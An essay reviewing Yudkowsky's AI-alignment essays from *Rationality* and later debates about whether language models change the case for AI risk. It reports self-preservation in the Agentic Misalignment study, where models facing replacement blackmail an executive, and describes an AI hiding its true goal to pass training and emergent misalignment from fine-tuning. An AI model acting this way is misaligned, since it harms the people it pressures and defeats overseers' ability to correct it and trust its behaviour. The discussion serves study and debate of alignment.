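*The Futility of Emergence* applies the test to a modern idea. People call a behavior emergent when it arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. Yudkowsky objects that this is true of everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent conveys little more than that it isn't a quark. He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence that describes intelligence as an emergent product of firing neurons, since the sentence is just as informative without it.

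"Say Not 'Complexity'" recounts a conversation with Marcello, a gifted student who later worked with Yudkowsky on AI theory. Yudkowsky asked how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began to say that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another, and Yudkowsky stopped him. "Complexity" doesn't describe any algorithm, so by using the word Marcello skipped the step that neither of them knew how to build. The podcast site Fourble lists the two essays as episodes 37 and 38 of *Rationality*.

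The point about explanation has held up fairly well. *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 criticism by a self-described speculator, proposes more quantifiable measures of emergence. But if someone can measure emergence, a claim that a system has it can be shown wrong, which is what Yudkowsky asked for.

The essays have held up less well as engineering advice. Developers trained large networks on huge amounts of text, and the resulting language models can write programs and answer difficult questions, though nobody first worked out how to build each ability. Saying that an ability "emerged" still doesn't explain how the model does it. But a listener could easily come away with the mistaken belief that nobody can build intelligence before understanding it.

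### The Outcome Pump

*The Machine in the Ghost* introduces the optimization process, Yudkowsky's term for anything that reliably steers events into a small subset of a vast number of possible outcomes. Someone who plays chess against Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Evolution is also an optimization process, though it has no mind.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes such a process as an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine, and the probability that it resets time depends on what happens. Suppose the user flips a fair coin and sets the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails. A heads result then survives 1% of the time and a tails result 99%, which makes tails 99 times as likely as heads.

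The user is in a wheelchair, and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user scans a photo of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, quickly carrying it away from the center. The pump also has a regret button, but its settings make it extremely unlikely that anyone will press it. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

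The obvious fix, forbidding explosions, fails because the mother then falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer wouldn't need such instructions, because a person who wanted to help would never consider these plans. Yudkowsky compares this with biologists who expected group selection to make animals restrain their own breeding, because they had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of young females.

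The user wants the mother alive, uninjured and not traumatized, and would accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbor. A complete list of such judgments must be finite, because a brain is finite, but it would be very long. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular summary from 2012, makes the same point with a cake recipe that has to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

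### Why Friendly AI is hard

*Mere Goodness* applies this to Friendly AI, the kind with human values that MIRI hoped to build. "Fake Utility Functions" is about people who think they have found one simple principle that would make an AI safe. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the AI chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Someone might propose maximizing happiness and then argue that this also implies freedom, friendship and art. Yudkowsky thinks such people start out valuing freedom and then find a way to derive it from happiness. An AI that had only the principle would have no reason to reach the same conclusions, and might drug everyone to make them happy.

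"Magical Categories" considers an AI that learns its goal from examples. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed machines that learned to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then made it their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at recognizing expressions would not mistake the smiley faces for happy humans.

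Yudkowsky answered with a story about the US Army, though he admits it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly sorted every photo they had held back for testing. But when the Army tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Sorting the photos by weather gave the same result as sorting them by whether they contained a tank, so nothing in the data could show which distinction the researchers meant.

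This is a strong reply to Hibbard. The machine with the smiley faces would have learned a different category that matched all its training examples, so it would not have mistaken anything. The difference would matter only once the machine could make things that were not in any of those examples.

In "Value Is Fragile," Yudkowsky argues that getting most human values right wouldn't be enough, because losing even one could ruin the future. Minds without boredom might replay a single ideal experience forever, and a civilization without consciousness could be busy and inventive while nobody experienced any of it. Both examples remove a value completely, so they don't show that an AI which cared slightly too little about avoiding boredom would be nearly as bad.

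### Yudkowsky's own mistake

Yudkowsky once believed that a superintelligence would be moral by default. The sequence "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", in *Becoming Stronger*, describes his reasoning. If there was a real right and wrong, a mind far smarter than ours would discover it and act on it. If there wasn't, nothing the mind did could matter. Either way, he saw no need for special work on safety and wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible.

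Around 2000 Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality, at first mainly as a precaution. The technical work gradually undermined his belief that this was unnecessary. In "My Naturalistic Awakening" he describes coming to see an AI as a physical process that steers the world towards some outcome, much like the Outcome Pump. Such a process could learn everything about what humans consider right without being guided by any of it. He then realized that his original plan could have killed everyone if it had worked.

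The audiobook mostly leaves out how quickly this might happen. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower progress, spread across many developers. MIRI published the exchange separately as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Rationality* includes none of Hanson's posts, but at least one of Yudkowsky's, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", is in both books. In it, he argues that an AI able to rewrite its own code could use each improvement to make the next.

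A listener therefore hears the main idea behind rapid self-improvement without an economist's objections to it, which is a serious omission. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* had long found it implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed. The commenter had read a lot of MIRI's work and thought that deferring to it would have led to bad predictions. That criticism is about how suddenly the change comes, and AI could still speed up AI research without a sudden change.

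### Language models and human values

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should make MIRI more optimistic. He criticized the claim that it would be hard to specify human values. By specifying them, he meant producing something that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, but treated that as a different claim.

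GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett proposed that developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the specification. He also quoted a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom floods a room while filling a cauldron. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail like that.

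Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's goals, which is much harder than getting it into the system's knowledge. He compared progress on the easier problem to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

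Bensinger explained the difference by arguing that training tends to correct an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with bad goals can predict just as well as one with good goals. A commenter objected that developers choose what to reward and can punish bad behavior as reliably as false beliefs. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose developers want it to make diamonds, but whose real goal is to calculate digits of pi. If the AI has worked out what its developers want, it will make diamonds for as long as that helps it pursue its own goal, and training will reward it exactly as it would reward an AI that really valued diamonds.

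Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. He asked for concrete ways this ability would help control a superintelligence. One commenter suggested making AI systems think in text that people can read. Bensinger thought such ideas were worth researching but doubted that they solved a major part of the problem.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the web version of the Outcome Pump essay, so listeners to the 2015 recording won't hear it. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that AI would fail to understand human values, and that its example wasn't literally about an AI. Two readers who reviewed Barnett's post were unconvinced. One found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI, and the other still preferred to read it as one.

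Yudkowsky is right that the pump doesn't misunderstand anything, since it doesn't process English and does exactly what its settings specify. But the user fails because they can't write down everything they care about, and a language model makes that much less of an obstacle. It can identify blowing up the building as a terrible plan without a rule against explosions. The endless patches are therefore weaker evidence than they were in 2007. The tank story has aged better because it is about what a system actually learns from training.

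Experiments in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) support Bensinger's distinction between knowing and pursuing. The researchers gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Explicit instructions against blackmail made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use. Still, the developers had trained these models to be harmless, and that training did not reliably carry over to the scenario.

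Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training can also generalize much too broadly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the requests in the training examples explained that the code was for a security class. The result is worrying, but also somewhat encouraging for Barnett's side. If a little training can make a model behave worse in general, developers may also be able to train good behavior as a whole, without teaching each value separately.

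### The 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, presents his current view. Its audiobook lasts 6 hours 19 minutes, about an eighth as long as Castify's recording, and is the better choice for someone interested only in AI.

The Sequences and the 2025 book describe the same danger but differ on how it would arise. In the Sequences, programmers typically choose a goal and the AI pursues it too literally. In the 2025 book, developers train an AI without knowing what goals it ends up with, so they never get to specify one precisely. The proposed remedy has changed even more. Yudkowsky once hoped to build a Friendly AI himself, but he and Soares now want an international ban on building superintelligence.

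Critics have disputed the new premise. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether current methods produce alien motives, because models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training. It concedes that a model can know these concepts without being motivated by them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that the book comes closer than anything else to "a canonical case for AI doom", but complained that it lacks the evidence its title promises. The three run an AI company, and critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in whether that case is right.

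Their complaint resembles Yudkowsky's own about phlogiston. If an AI with bad goals would behave well during training, good behavior during training is weak evidence about its goals. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, and its supporters need to say what would count against it. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, gave one example in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody could trick into ignoring their safety training, without separate filters for bad requests and answers.
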